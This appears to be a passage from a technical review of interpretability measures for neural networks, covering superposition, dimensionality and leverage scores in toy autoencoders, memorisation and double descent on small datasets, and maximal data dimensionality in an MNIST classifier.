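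The difference may arise because the quadratic network has one large block, while the autoencoder has many small ones. A large block allows any division of capacity but makes each vector's squared length proportional to its capacity. The quadratic loss favours exactly this proportion, so the restriction does not increase the loss. Small blocks can be scaled independently, which allows more choice of lengths, but the capacities within each must add up to a whole number. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's loss favours the freedom to choose lengths, though they did not derive this. Block size also affects interpretability. With small blocks, the hidden space can be rotated so that each neuron responds to only a few features, while a large block has neurons that respond to many features under every rotation.

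### Totals in 3,200 trained autoencoders

Ivanov and colleagues measured how close trained networks come to the limit. They trained 3,200 tied ReLU autoencoders with 1,024 equally important features, using 32 widths from 16 to 512 dimensions and 50 levels of sparsity from 0 to 0.99, with two runs for each combination. The scores added up to about m throughout, though the total fell slightly below m when the features were very sparse, even though W still had full rank.

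In narrow networks, a total near m is weak evidence that training pushes the total towards m, because random vectors come close to it too. The squared projection of one random unit vector onto another averages 1/m, so the scores of n random unit vectors add up to roughly nm/(n + m − 1). With 1,024 vectors, this is 98.6% of the limit in 16 dimensions but only 67% in 512, so the wide networks provide stronger evidence.

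Ivanov and colleagues derive that if the scores sum to exactly m, each represented feature lies in a single eigenspace, the subspace spanned by all the principal axes with the same eigenvalue λ. The feature's score is then D_i = ‖W_i‖²/λ, so on a graph of scores against squared lengths, the features fall on straight lines through the origin, one for each eigenvalue. For unit vectors, a triangle has eigenvalue 3/2 and lies on a line with slope 2/3, while an antipodal pair has eigenvalue 2 and lies on a line with slope 1/2. This result restates, in terms of eigenvalues, the block structure that Scherlis and colleagues had already proved.

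An eigenspace can have many more dimensions than a single shape. If a network arranges 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs of equal length, all 30 axes have the same eigenvalue, and the single eigenspace is the whole hidden space. The theorem then requires only that the features be evenly spread, so we can't infer from it that they form pairs.

The trained networks only approximately meet the theorem's condition, so Ivanov and colleagues also analyzed the approximate case. The shortfall r − Σ_i D_i equals the sum of the gaps ℓ_i − D_i. If Σ_i D_i is within 1% of its limit r, the features whose dimensionality is at least 10% below their leverage score can hold at most 10% of the total leverage. They may still make up more than 10% of the features, because features with short vectors usually have little leverage.

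A vector can also have a small gap without lying in a single eigenspace. For example, a vector split equally between axes with eigenvalues 1 and 1.2 has a dimensionality less than 1% below its leverage score. So near the limit, most of the leverage belongs to features whose axes have similar eigenvalues, a weaker condition than the theorem's conclusion.

Ivanov and colleagues tested the linear relation directly on the 3,276,800 features in their networks. They grouped the features into clusters, fitted a line to each cluster and compared its slope with 1/λ. Features from less sparse data were more tightly confined to single eigenspaces than very sparse features were. They verified only in toy models that the total comes close to m, so the relation remains untested in networks trained on natural data.

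### What a decoder can recover

For uncorrelated features with equal variance, both scores give the fraction of a feature's variance that a linear readout explains. Scherlis and colleagues showed that D_i is this fraction for the reading W_i · h after the best rescaling, which equals the squared correlation between the feature and the reading. They suspected, but did not check, that the leverage score ℓ_i is the fraction for the best possible linear readout. This follows from the standard regression formula. If the features have variance 1, the covariance of feature i with h is W_i and the covariance matrix of h is WWᵀ, so the best linear readout explains a fraction W_iᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺W_i = ℓ_i, where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse.

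The limit on the total therefore means that the fractions of variance linear readouts can explain, summed over all such features, never exceed the rank of W. A nonlinear decoder is not subject to this limit.

The earlier example of two on-off features in one dimension, with W = (1, −1), shows the difference. Both features have D = 1/2, and the best linear readout explains half the variance of each, because the hidden number x_1 − x_2 has twice the variance of either feature alone. The ReLU decoder has an expected squared error of p² per feature. Since each feature has variance p(1 − p), Shi and colleagues find that this decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of it, which is 89% when p = 0.1 and 99% when p = 0.01. The two features' fractions add up to almost 2 in a one-dimensional space.

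Other ways of storing the same two features in one dimension separate the score from recovery even further.

| W | D of the two features | Variance explained by the best linear readout | Variance explained by a nonlinear decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | nearly all of both when p is small (ReLU) |
| (1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | at most 1/2 of each (any decoder) |
| (1, 2) | 1/5, 4/5 | 1/5, 4/5 | all of both (lookup table) |

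With W = (1, 1), the two features merge, and no decoder can separate them. With W = (1, 2), the four combinations of features give the hidden values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a lookup table recovers both features perfectly, including the one with a score of 1/5. The lookup works because the features are binary and the hidden value has no noise.

When features are correlated, the score also no longer tracks how well a linear readout can recover them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* argues that the usual view of overlap as interference to be minimised is incomplete for realistic data. If two features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, storing them as (1, 1) lets a linear readout explain 90% of the variance of each, because each feature carries information about the other. Storing them as (1, −1) reduces this to 10%, although both features score 1/2 in either case.

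The width a layer needs also depends on the decoder. Suppose that at most k of n features are active at once (k is now a count, not the kurtosis), with values between −1 and 1. Shi and colleagues review a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that a single fixed linear map needs a width that grows roughly as k², ignoring logarithmic factors, to recover every such combination to within a fixed error. Sparse optimisation, which searches for a combination of few active features that would produce the observed hidden vector, can recover the values exactly with a width that grows as k log(n/k), but this is guaranteed only for suitable sets of feature vectors, such as certain random ones.

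A feature that a decoder can recover may still have no effect on the network's output. If every weight vector in the next layer is orthogonal to W_i, changing the value of feature i changes nothing downstream, even if D_i is 1. This cannot happen to a represented feature in the tied autoencoder, because the output layer uses the same vectors that store the features. For networks with separate output weights, Shi and colleagues require researchers to show that a feature is used by removing or altering it and observing whether the network's behaviour changes through the expected pathway.

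## An autoencoder trained on a small dataset

Elhage and colleagues generated new inputs throughout training, so their autoencoders had no fixed set of examples to memorise. Henighan and colleagues limited the training set to T examples to learn what happens inside a network when it overfits. They suspected that superposition was involved. A language model that recites texts word for word could use one neuron for each text, but it would soon run out of neurons. Texts seemed ideal for sharing dimensions instead, because only one occurs at a time.

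Henighan's team used the tied ReLU autoencoder with n = 10,000 equally important features and m = 2 hidden dimensions, which let them plot the hidden vectors. Each feature was zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, so an average example had about ten active features. They scaled every example to length 1 and trained each network for 50,000 updates, each on all T examples. They also used weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each step. Clean results required careful tuning, and in some experiments the team trained several networks from different starting weights and kept the one with the lowest training loss.

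### A polygon of examples

When T was small, the feature vectors were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. Each example had a sample dimensionality of m/T = 2/T, and all the features had low feature dimensionality.

A simplified case shows how a network can store a whole training set in a plane. Because the inputs are never negative, two examples are orthogonal only if they have no active feature in common. Two examples in this experiment share an active feature about 1% of the time, so small training sets are nearly orthogonal. If the T examples are exactly orthogonal, the weights

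W = h_1X_1ᵀ + h_2X_2ᵀ + … + h_TX_Tᵀ

send each example X_i to any hidden vector h_i we choose. Let these hidden vectors be the corners of a regular polygon, at distance ρ from its centre. For the input X_i, the output before the offsets and the ReLU is a mixture of all the stored examples, in which example X_j has the coefficient

h_i · h_j = ρ² cos θ_ij

where θ_ij is the angle between the two corners. The correct example has the largest coefficient, ρ². If each entry k that is active in example j has an offset of −(ρ² − 1)X_jk, the coefficient of the correct example drops to 1. The ReLU removes all the other examples as long as

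ρ² ≥ 1 / (1 − cos(360°/T))

For five examples the minimum squared length is 1.447, the same as five features arranged in a pentagon need to cancel their interference completely. The minimum length ρ grows almost in proportion to T, from 1.2 for five examples to 6.8 for thirty and 225 for a thousand. In a large polygon, the coefficients of neighbouring examples are also almost equal, so separating them requires very precise arithmetic. Henighan and colleagues note that with unlimited numerical precision the network could memorise any number of orthogonal examples of length 1. In their trained networks, the hidden vectors were longest at about T = 30, became much shorter at intermediate dataset sizes, and then levelled off.

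The same construction explains the low feature scores. If a feature has the value X_ik in example i, its vector is X_ik h_i, which points in the same direction as the example's hidden vector, h_i. Its feature dimensionality is X_ik² × 2/T, so the scores of an example's active features add up to the example's score. With ten training examples, each example scores 0.2, and its ten or so active features score about 0.02 on average.

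Storing examples this way does not help with new inputs. An unseen input is rarely similar enough to a stored example to overcome the offsets, so the simplified network usually outputs zeros. Since every input has length 1, the squared error is then exactly 1.

### A pentagon of features

When T was large, five features had high scores and formed a pentagon, and the network barely represented the other 9,995. The hidden vectors of the training examples also formed a pentagon, apart from a few outliers, because an example very rarely contains more than one of the five features.

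Guo and colleagues' narrow networks also ignored some features, even with unlimited data. Ignoring a feature adds the same error at every width, whereas representing it adds interference, which is worse in narrow networks. The critical width, above which a network represents every feature, grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. With E = 10 and n = 10,000, this is about 69, up to a constant factor, so a two-dimensional network is far below the critical width. The formula assumes many dimensions and many active features, so it is only a rough guide here and does not predict the number five.

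The features in a regular pentagon should each score 2/5, but these scored noticeably less. Henighan's team attributed the difference to the other 9,995 features, whose small contributions add up in the denominator. For example, suppose that each of the other vectors is one hundredth as long as a pentagon vector and that they point evenly in all directions. Their squared projections onto a pentagon vector's direction then average 1/20,000 of that vector's squared length. Together they add about 0.5 to the denominator, raising it from 2.5 to 3 and lowering the score from 2/5 to 1/3.

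The pentagon barely lowers the test loss. Each feature accounts for one ten-thousandth of an input's squared length on average, so even reproducing five features perfectly would lower the loss only from 1 to 0.9995.

### The peak in between

At intermediate dataset sizes, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear shape, and both kinds of score were low. The test loss, averaged over four random training sets of each size, rose to a peak in this range and then fell. This is a case of double descent, in which the error on unseen data rises and then falls as the dataset, the network or the training time grows.

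Simple counts may explain why neither strategy works well at intermediate dataset sizes. With 1,000 examples, each feature appears in one example on average, and each example shares a feature with about ten others. These shared features make it harder to store the examples separately, because the network has only one vector and one offset per feature to reproduce that feature's values in several examples. Most features have also appeared in too few combinations for the network to tell them apart from the features that accompany them.

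Researchers often study double descent with noisy data. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024), for instance, reports that an autoencoder trained on 10,000 examples did worse on unseen data than one trained on 5,000, when 70% of the samples contained strong noise. Henighan and colleagues added no noise and used the inputs themselves as targets. They argue that compression has a similar effect to noise. A linear map to two numbers cannot preserve 10,000 features, so some reconstruction error is unavoidable. A network can reduce this error on particular training examples, but in ways that do not carry over to new ones.

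The peak also appeared with other numbers of hidden dimensions. Henighan's team trained four networks for each of many combinations of T and m and found regions where more data, or more hidden dimensions, increased the test loss. They also studied networks with m = 4, which were easier to train reliably. Weaker weight decay and longer training both made the peak higher, and raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 1 removed it.

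### What sets the point of transition

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment with two hidden dimensions for a comment published with the paper. Jermyn found the same three regimes and similar arrangements of vectors, but very different numbers.

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate regime begins | T ≈ 700 | T ≈ 100 |
| Regime with a pentagon of features begins | T ≈ 5,000 | T ≈ 20,000 |
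| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

A network that always outputs zeros has a test loss of 1. At its peak, the original networks' loss was only about 1% higher, while some of Jermyn's networks produced enormous wrong outputs. Jermyn's offsets were also about three times as large at their peak. Neither Jermyn nor Henighan's team found the cause, though Henighan's team suspected a difference in training settings. The three regimes are therefore much better established than their boundaries or the height of the peak.

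Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, also replicated most of the findings, using a tenth as many features and less sparse inputs. Double descent appeared in this setup too, and also when Hobbhahn used other loss functions or added a ReLU between the layers. Hobbhahn concluded that double descent was probably a fairly regular phenomenon.

Jermyn then tested two explanations for the dataset size at which networks begin to represent general features. One was that storing examples eventually fails because weight decay limits the length of the vectors. If so, stronger weight decay should make the transition happen at smaller dataset sizes. The other was that each feature must appear several times, in different combinations, before the network can distinguish it from others. The transition should then depend on T(1 − S), the expected number of examples in which a given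 feature is active.

Changing the weight decay did not move the transition. When Jermyn varied the sparsity S, the jump in feature dimensionality occurred at very different dataset sizes, but always at about ten appearances per feature. The transitions in the table correspond to about five and twenty appearances per feature, so ten is only approximate. The curves also lined up less well in networks with more hidden dimensions. Jermyn could not explain why the highest feature scores declined again as the datasets grew beyond the transition.

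A limit on how much a network can store might explain some of the same results. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style language models on random sequences and estimated that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Double descent began when the information in the dataset exceeded the model's total capacity.

Jermyn's experiment with sparsity doesn't clearly separate this explanation from the one based on feature counts. If features become ten times as common, each example contains ten times as many active features and nearly ten times as much information. A network of fixed capacity would then fill up after about a tenth as many examples, when it would also have seen each feature as many times as before. Varying the number of hidden dimensions would be a better test, because it changes the number of parameters but not how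 often each feature appears.

### Repeated examples

Large datasets often contain duplicates, so Jermyn also studied what happens when one example appears several times. Two or three copies made no visible difference. With more copies, the network stored the repeated example alongside general features. In one network trained on 30,000 examples, an example that appeared five times took one of the five places in the pentagon, and the network learned only four features. When there were several repeated examples, each displaced a feature. When there were more than five repeated examples, the network stored five of them and no general features.

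Jermyn estimated how many copies this takes by comparing the two uses of a place in the arrangement. A feature appears in about T(1 − S) examples. If reproducing it once reduces the loss by A, learning it perfectly reduces the total loss by

A × T(1 − S)

A single example contains about n(1 − S) active features. If it appears R times, memorising it perfectly reduces the total loss by

R × n × A(1 − S)

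Memorising the example is more beneficial when R > T/n, whatever the sparsity. The same result follows more directly from scaling each example to length 1, because the squared lengths of all T examples then add up to T. Each of the n features accounts for T/n of this total on average, while R copies of one example account for R.

This argument leaves out constant factors, such as the effect of interference on each option. To test it, Jermyn trained networks with two hidden dimensions on datasets that contained one repeated example, using either 10,000 features with S = 0.999 or 1,000 features with S = 0.99. Jermyn counted the example as memorised if its sample dimensionality was in the top 0.1% of the dataset. At larger values of T/n, the line

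R = 0.4 × T/n

separated the memorised examples from the others. At smaller values, networks needed more than T/n copies. This agrees with the network trained on 30,000 examples if it had the usual 10,000 features, because T/n was then 3 and five copies were enough. The results were noisy, and the top 0.1% is only a rough sign of memorisation.

Some networks near the boundary stored the repeated example during training and later lost it. In datasets without repeats, some networks in the intermediate regime briefly learned general features and then lost them. The final scores therefore do not show everything a network represented during training.

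Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, later proved a related result for a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove noise from its inputs. Their network has a ReLU in its hidden layer, and their proof assumes that the training data fall into well-separated clusters. If some clusters consist of copies of a single example and others contain many different examples, the loss has a local minimum at which the network memorises each duplicated example, storing it in a separate column of its weights, and generalises from the other clusters by learning their general statistics.

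### Memorisation with and without shared dimensions

Henighan and colleagues summarised their main finding as "Overfitting corresponds to storing data points, rather than features, in superposition." They called this theory of overfitting naive and expected it to be too simple for real networks.

The sample scores alone are weak evidence for it. A limit proved by Scherlis and colleagues implies that the scores of T examples in two dimensions add up to at most 2, so their average can't exceed 2/T and has to fall as the dataset grows, whatever the network has learned. Even a network with random weights would have an average close to 2/T, though its individual scores would vary widely because its hidden vectors differ in length.

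The plots of the hidden vectors are stronger evidence, since they show equal lengths and regular gaps that random weights would not produce. The feature scores are also more informative than the sample scores. The number of features stays at 10,000 for every dataset size, so enlarging the dataset cannot by itself cause the jump in five of the feature scores.

Henighan and colleagues used very sparse inputs and scaled them so that the examples would be orthogonal and similar in length, because networks treated such examples as features most clearly. Scaling mattered partly because the weights were tied. With separate output weights, a network can store examples of unequal length, but their hidden vectors no longer form a perfect polygon. Even with sparse, scaled inputs, networks with two hidden dimensions sometimes arranged the examples on two circles of different sizes and failed to merge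 the circles.

Because the examples are nearly orthogonal, it is also hard to distinguish examples from features. If no two examples share an active feature, each feature occurs only in one fixed combination with others. The training set then contains no evidence that the combination consists of ten independent features, and treating it as a single feature describes the data just as well with fewer directions. The network fails on new inputs because they combine the features in ways that don't appear in such a small sample.

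But memorisation does not require superposition. In Henighan's networks, the examples had to overlap because there were only two hidden dimensions. In the setting that Zhang and colleagues studied, a network with at least as many hidden neurons as training examples can store each example in the weights of its own neuron. They proved that this solution is a local minimum of the loss when the examples are negatively correlated, and a network trained on five photographs of faces did store them this way. Each example then activates almost only its own neuron, so the hidden vectors are nearly orthogonal and every sample dimensionality is close to 1. With 10,000 photographs, the network learned general statistics of the images instead.

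Memorised examples can thus have high sample dimensionality in a wide network, though in a narrow one they all have low scores. Zhang's team instead detected memorisation using the standard deviation of an example's activations across neurons, which is high when a few neurons respond much more strongly than the rest. In three image generators, including Stable Diffusion, a memorised image ranked above a non-memorised one in at least 98.7% of comparisons. Unlike sample dimensionality, this measure depends on the choice of neuron axes.

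Later studies of larger networks support parts of the theory but have not tested it directly. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) divided the weights of language and image models into components according to how strongly a small change in each one affects the loss, averaged over many inputs. The loss on an individual memorised example is very sensitive to changes in certain directions, but these directions differ between examples, so their average effect is small. Removing the components with the smallest average effect suppressed recitation of memorised text.

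This agrees with the idea that memorised examples have their own directions, but those directions are in the weights, and the experiment did not measure how much the examples' hidden vectors overlap. Removing the components also made the language models worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, so the components are not used only for verbatim memorisation. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that memorisation in the Pythia language models was spread across the network, with peaks in the lower layers and the feedforward blocks. This is compatible with superposition, but it could also occur if each layer stored part of an example in dimensions dedicated to that example.

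In real networks, a memorised example is also likely to activate general features it shares with other examples, which lowers its sample dimensionality. Chris Olah, one of Henighan's co-authors, proposed maximal data dimensionality to account for this and tried it on a classifier of handwritten digits.

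## A digit classifier and its unusual examples

Olah's test network was a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. It had a single hidden layer of 512 neurons and learned to identify the digit, not to reproduce the image. In a comment published with the paper by Henighan and colleagues, Olah described it as only slightly less of a toy than the autoencoder. Its inputs were not built from a known list of features, so there were no vectors W_i to put into the formula for feature dimensionality. Dimensionality is easier to compute for training examples because the examples are known, and running image i through the network gives its hidden vector h_i.

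### Searching for an example's best direction

A memorised image can have a low sample dimensionality if it shares a feature with many other images. Suppose that 100 images share a general feature and all have the hidden vector (1, 0). One further image has the vector (1, 1), because the network also has a response specific to that image. Its sample dimensionality is 2 / (2 + 100 × 1/2) = 0.04, although no other image has a component along the second axis.

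Olah therefore allowed any direction v in place of the example's own:

D*_i = sup_v (v · h_i)² / Σ_j (v · h_j)²

Here "sup" means the largest value over all directions along which at least one example has a component. The result, called the example's maximal data dimensionality, is its largest share of the squared activation along any single direction. For the special image, v = (0, 1) gives a score of 1. For each of the other 100 images, the highest score is 1/100, given by v = (1, −1), which is at right angles to the special image.

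D*_i is never below the sample dimensionality, because h_i itself is one of the directions that v can take.

### The exact solution

The best direction can be calculated without a search, because D*_i is the leverage score of h_i. Padmanabhan, Woodruff and Zhang (2023), in *Computing Approximate ℓ_p Sensitivities*, state this identity for the rows of any matrix, and Raj, Musco and Mackey (2019), in *Importance Sampling via Local Sensitivity*, give a more general version. To derive it, let H be the m × m matrix Σ_j h_jh_jᵀ. The denominator of D*_i is then vᵀHv. Now substitute u = H^{1/2}v, which gives

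(v · h_i)² / vᵀHv = (u · H^{−1/2}h_i)² / ‖u‖²

The right-hand side is the squared length of the projection of H^{−1/2}h_i onto the direction of u. It is largest when u points the same way as H^{−1/2}h_i, and so

D*_i = ‖H^{−1/2}h_i‖² = h_iᵀH⁻¹h_i

If H has no inverse, the pseudoinverse takes its place.

Leverage scores add up to the rank of the set, which is at most 512 in this network. With 50,000 training images, the average score is at most 512/50,000, or about 0.01, whatever the network has learned. No single score can exceed 1, which is about 98 times that upper limit on the average.

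Marius Hobbhahn, who had also replicated the autoencoder experiment, studied the measure further in *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension* (Hobbhahn, 2023). Hobbhahn searched for the best v by iterative optimisation, which took about a minute for 50,000 images in parallel and about five hours one image at a time. If the search stops too early, the scores form a plausible curve that leads to wrong conclusions. On Olah's advice, Hobbhahn checked that the scores added up to the number of live neurons, which are those with a nonzero output for at least one image.

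The closed form explains this check. The number of live neurons equals the rank unless some neurons' activations are linear combinations of others'. An unfinished search can make the scores too low but never too high, because no v gives a value above the maximum. The exact calculation avoids this error and needs only one 512 × 512 matrix inverse for all the images.

Olah noted that D*_i is closely related to how likely an example is under a Gaussian distribution fitted to the activations. For a Gaussian with mean zero, the log-likelihood of h_i equals a constant minus T × D*_i / 2, so images with higher D*_i are less likely under this Gaussian. According to Musco's lecture slides (2022, *COMPSCI 690RA*), statisticians first used leverage scores to find outliers.

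### Olah's odd digits

Most images had roughly the same score in Olah's classifier, with a few outliers at both ends. The highest scores were almost 100 times the typical score, and the images with these scores tended to look odd. Olah was tempted to believe that the network had memorised these images as special cases, but called the evidence "far from conclusive".

A factor of almost 100 is close to the largest possible. If the typical score is near the average of 0.01, the unusual digits score close to 1, meaning each has a direction along which hardly any other image activates the hidden layer. Chance alone would not produce such scores in featureless data, since about 95% of 50,000 random Gaussian vectors in 512 dimensions would score between 0.009 and 0.0115. But the outliers may come from the images themselves, because an unusual image can produce an unusual hidden vector whether or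 not the network has memorised it.

Olah also saw the result as a possible example of mechanistic anomaly detection, which means detecting when a network reaches a decision for a different reason than usual. He did not expect every special case to be so easy to find, since superposition could hide some.

### Changing the network and its training

Hobbhahn trained the same kind of classifier, with a ReLU in the hidden layer, on 50,000 MNIST images. The scores, sorted from high to low, formed almost the same curve. Unusual digits were at the high end and ordinary ones in the middle. Images that closely resembled one another were near the low end, but the very lowest scores again belonged to strange images, which Hobbhahn thought the network had not learned.

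This order depends partly on how the images are prepared. Olah had scaled every image to the same length. Without scaling, thick digits came out as exceptions because their many inked pixels produce longer hidden vectors. Average scores also differed by digit, with zeros higher than ones and fives higher than eights.

Hobbhahn ran several further tests on 5,000 images to save time. The image rankings were similar across networks that differed only in random seed, with a rank correlation above 0.87 between every pair of networks (1 means an identical order). Their curves were nearly the same except at the low end, where one stopped at about 0.01 and another fell to 0.0001. All these networks classified every training image correctly, so misclassified images cannot explain the difference. Hobbhahn suspected a fault in the implementation or in the measure. An unfinished search is a likely candidate,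 because it makes scores too low.

Networks with more hidden neurons had higher curves with much the same shape, and networks closer in size ranked the images more similarly. The scores must add up to the rank, so doubling the number of live neurons normally doubles the average score even if the network has learned nothing. This makes the curve's height less informative than its shape, though Hobbhahn explained the greater height by arguing that more neurons allow more unique features. The curve became flatter in the middle as the dataset grew, which would make sense if a larger dataset contains more images that common features describe well.

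Weight decay had almost no effect. Hobbhahn expected stronger weight decay to reduce memorisation and flatten the curve, but the slight change at the low end went in the opposite direction.

### Nearly the same curve before training

The result hardest to reconcile with Olah's interpretation came from comparing networks at different stages of training. The curve hardly changed, and the rank correlations were very high even between the randomly initialised network and the trained ones. Hobbhahn also computed the scores after each of the first ten batches of 500 images and again found little change. Hobbhahn had no good explanation, but considered that the measure might be flawed or that networks might change their features little during training.

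One commenter on the post objected that we can learn nothing about the trained network from a shape already present at initialisation. Other measures have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested common quality scores for sparse autoencoders, which extract interpretable features from a language model's activations. In many settings the scores were similar for trained models and models with random weights, so the researchers recommend routinely comparing trained networks with randomised ones.

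The closed form suggests why D* behaves this way. Applying an invertible linear transformation to all the hidden vectors leaves every score unchanged, because the factor H⁻¹ cancels the transformation. If a hidden layer had no ReLU or offsets and at least as many neurons as the image has pixels, any full-rank weights, trained or random, would give exactly the leverage scores of the raw pixels.

The MNIST classifier has 512 neurons for 784 pixels, and it has a ReLU, so training can change its scores. But if training only stretches the directions that help distinguish digits and shrinks the others, D* does not change. The agreement between random seeds is therefore weak evidence that the networks learned the same special cases. They all received the same images, and their rankings might have agreed nearly as well before training.

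Another drawback of ignoring scale is that an image can keep a high score even when its hidden vector is almost identical to the others. In the example with 101 images, this happens to the last image, whose score stays at 1 when its special component is shortened from 1 to 0.001. Raj and colleagues' version adds a penalty λ‖v‖² to the denominator, which reduces the weight of directions with little activation. With λ = 0.01, the image at (1, 1) scores 0.99, while the image at (1, 0.001) scores only 0.01. This version would respond to stretching and shrinking in the hidden layer, but λ has to suit the scale of the activations.

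### A case where training shapes the curve

The best evidence for the measure comes from the autoencoders in the replication, whose training sets spanned the change from storing examples to storing features. Hobbhahn computed D* for these models and predicted a high, flat curve for small datasets, because every memorised example would have a similar share of the space. For large datasets, the curve should start with a plateau of examples that contain learned features and then fall. The plots seemed to show both patterns. Hobbhahn called this mild evidence, partly because stretching the curves to the same length could have distorted their appearance.

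The scores in two dimensions still add up to 2, so the curve has to fall as the dataset grows. The curve's flatness is better evidence than its fall, because random weights would produce a steep curve. Training visibly changes the distribution of scores here, unlike in the MNIST classifier.

But the autoencoder also shows that a high score doesn't always indicate memorisation. If a network trained on a large dataset represents five features, as in the original experiment, and each is active in 1% of the examples, then about 5% of the examples contain at least one of these features. Their scores make up nearly all of the total of 2, or about 40/T each, while the other examples score close to 0. The highest scores belong to examples with general features. So we need further evidence that the images at the top of the MNIST curve are special cases before concluding that the network memorised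 them.

### Telling memorised images from odd ones

D* depends only on the hidden vectors, while memorising an image in a classifier means fitting its label. Linear regression shows how the two are related. Suppose we fix the hidden layer and fit a linear readout to the labels by least squares. A standard result gives the effect of including image i in the training set on the readout's prediction for that image:

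change in prediction = D*_i × (label of i − prediction without i)

If D*_i is close to 1, the readout fits the image's label almost perfectly, even if the label is wrong, whereas at 0.01 including the image corrects only 1% of the error. A high score therefore makes memorisation possible, but the image is memorised only if the other images would lead to the wrong prediction. An oddly drawn but unmistakable zero could score close to 1 without being memorised in this sense. In an actual classifier, the hidden layer also adapts to each image, so the formula covers only part of the effect.

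Misclassified training images don't support a simple reading of the scores either. Their scores were spread almost evenly over the range, although Hobbhahn had expected them to be low because the network had failed to learn these images. There were few such images, only 21 when the inputs were scaled. When Hobbhahn stopped training after 1 to 40 iterations, there were more errors, and they were slightly more common among the high scores. This would fit the idea that the score measures how odd an image is, if odd images take longer to learn. A commenter suggested that other errors have ordinary scores because the network applies its usual features and gets the wrong answer, for example when a 2 looks much like an 8. The same commenter suspected that the excess among the high scores was left over from initialisation, because it seemed to shrink after a few iterations.

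Another commenter, writing about Olah's original result, proposed computing the curve for images that the network had not seen in training. This would be a good test. The weights of an untrained network depend on neither set of images, so both sets should start with the same distribution of scores, and any difference after training must come from learning. Very high scores should become more common among the training images than the unseen ones if the measure detects memorisation, but equally common in both if it detects only oddness.

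The closed form makes the test easy to run. For an unseen image with hidden vector h, one calculates s = hᵀH⁻¹h, with H taken from the training set. Padmanabhan and colleagues give an identity that converts s into s / (1 + s), the score the image would have if it belonged to that set.

Comparing D* with a direct measure of memorisation would also help. A common one, due to Feldman and Zhang, measures how much a model's correct prediction on an example depends on training on that example. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) makes this comparison for a different geometric score, which measures how well an example's surroundings in the network's output space match the rest of its class. Nearly all of the 32 training examples with the lowest geometric scores had the maximum memorisation score.

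A similar match for D* would not be enough by itself. *APEX* (2026) notes that memorisation scores tend to be high for atypical or hard examples, so even a measure of how odd the images are would probably correlate with them. D* scores from the trained network would also have to predict memorisation better than D* scores from the same network before training.

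## Carrying the measures over to a feedforward network

Olah and Hobbhahn scored only the examples in their digit classifiers, because they had no list of features to score. Göring and colleagues scored both features and examples in a feedforward network trained on an artificial task with known inputs. (Their paper is also listed under the title *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*.) They write that there is no canonical way to extend the two measures from an autoencoder to an overparameterised feedforward network, and they choose to apply both formulas to each layer separately. W_i comes from the layer's weight matrix, and h_i is the vector that training example i produces in that layer.

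The network has 30 inputs, each either +1 or −1, followed by four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons and a single output. Each hidden layer computes

h = Wa + b

where a holds the outputs of the previous layer (or the inputs themselves), and then passes ReLU(h) to the next layer. The formulas look the same as before, but they leave open several choices that the autoencoder had settled. The effects of these choices can be calculated. Except where a named source reports them, the figures given for this network are such calculations, not measurements from a trained network.

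### Rows or columns of the weight matrix

The first weight matrix has 2,000 rows and 30 columns. Each column contains one input's outgoing weights, which give the direction in which that input moves the hidden vector. Each row contains one neuron's incoming weights. Göring and colleagues do not say whether W_i is a row or a column.

The paper's other definitions mostly support using the columns of the first matrix as feature vectors. The paper defines a feature as a direction in the layer's hidden space, so its vector must have 2,000 entries, as a column does, while a row has only 30. The paper also takes the hidden vector before the ReLU. Apart from the offsets b, this vector is a sum of columns weighted by the previous layer's outputs, just as the autoencoder's hidden vector is a weighted sum of feature vectors. The match is imperfect because the paper's formula for this sum has as many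 features as the layer has neurons, but the first matrix has only 30 columns.

The choice matters even before training. By the earlier estimate for random vectors, n vectors of similar length in m dimensions have an average score of about

m / (m + n − 1)

| Weight matrix | Vectors scored | n | m | Score of random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | outgoing weights of each input | 30 | 2,000 | 0.99 |
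| First hidden layer | incoming weights of each neuron | 2,000 | 30 | 0.015 |
| Later hidden layers | either | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 |

Depending on the reading, the same random matrix seems either to give every feature its own dimension or to crowd the features heavily. The total is about 29.6 under both readings, just below the limit of 30 set by the rank, so it doesn't show which one someone used.

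In the later layers, random vectors score about 0.50, as does a feature in an antipodal pair. With 2,000 random Gaussian vectors in 2,000 dimensions, about 95% of the scores lie between 0.48 and 0.52, so a histogram has a sharp peak at 1/2 even though the matrix has no structure. The individual cosines distinguish the two cases. A feature in an antipodal pair has a cosine of −1 with one partner, while a random vector has small cosines with all 1,999 others, typically about 0.02 in size, whose squares add up to about 1.

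The obvious remedy is to compare each trained matrix with a random one of the same shape. But training also changes the lengths of the vectors, and a fair baseline has to keep the trained lengths and randomise only the directions. The expected score is then roughly

‖W_i‖² / (‖W_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} ‖W_j‖² / m)

Suppose eight of the 30 inputs have outgoing vectors of length 1 and the other 22 have shrunk to length 0.05. If their directions are random, the long vectors score almost 1 and the short ones still score 0.38. If the short vectors shrink to 0.01, their score drops to 0.02. In a layer this wide, a feature's score can stay high until its vector is far shorter than the others.

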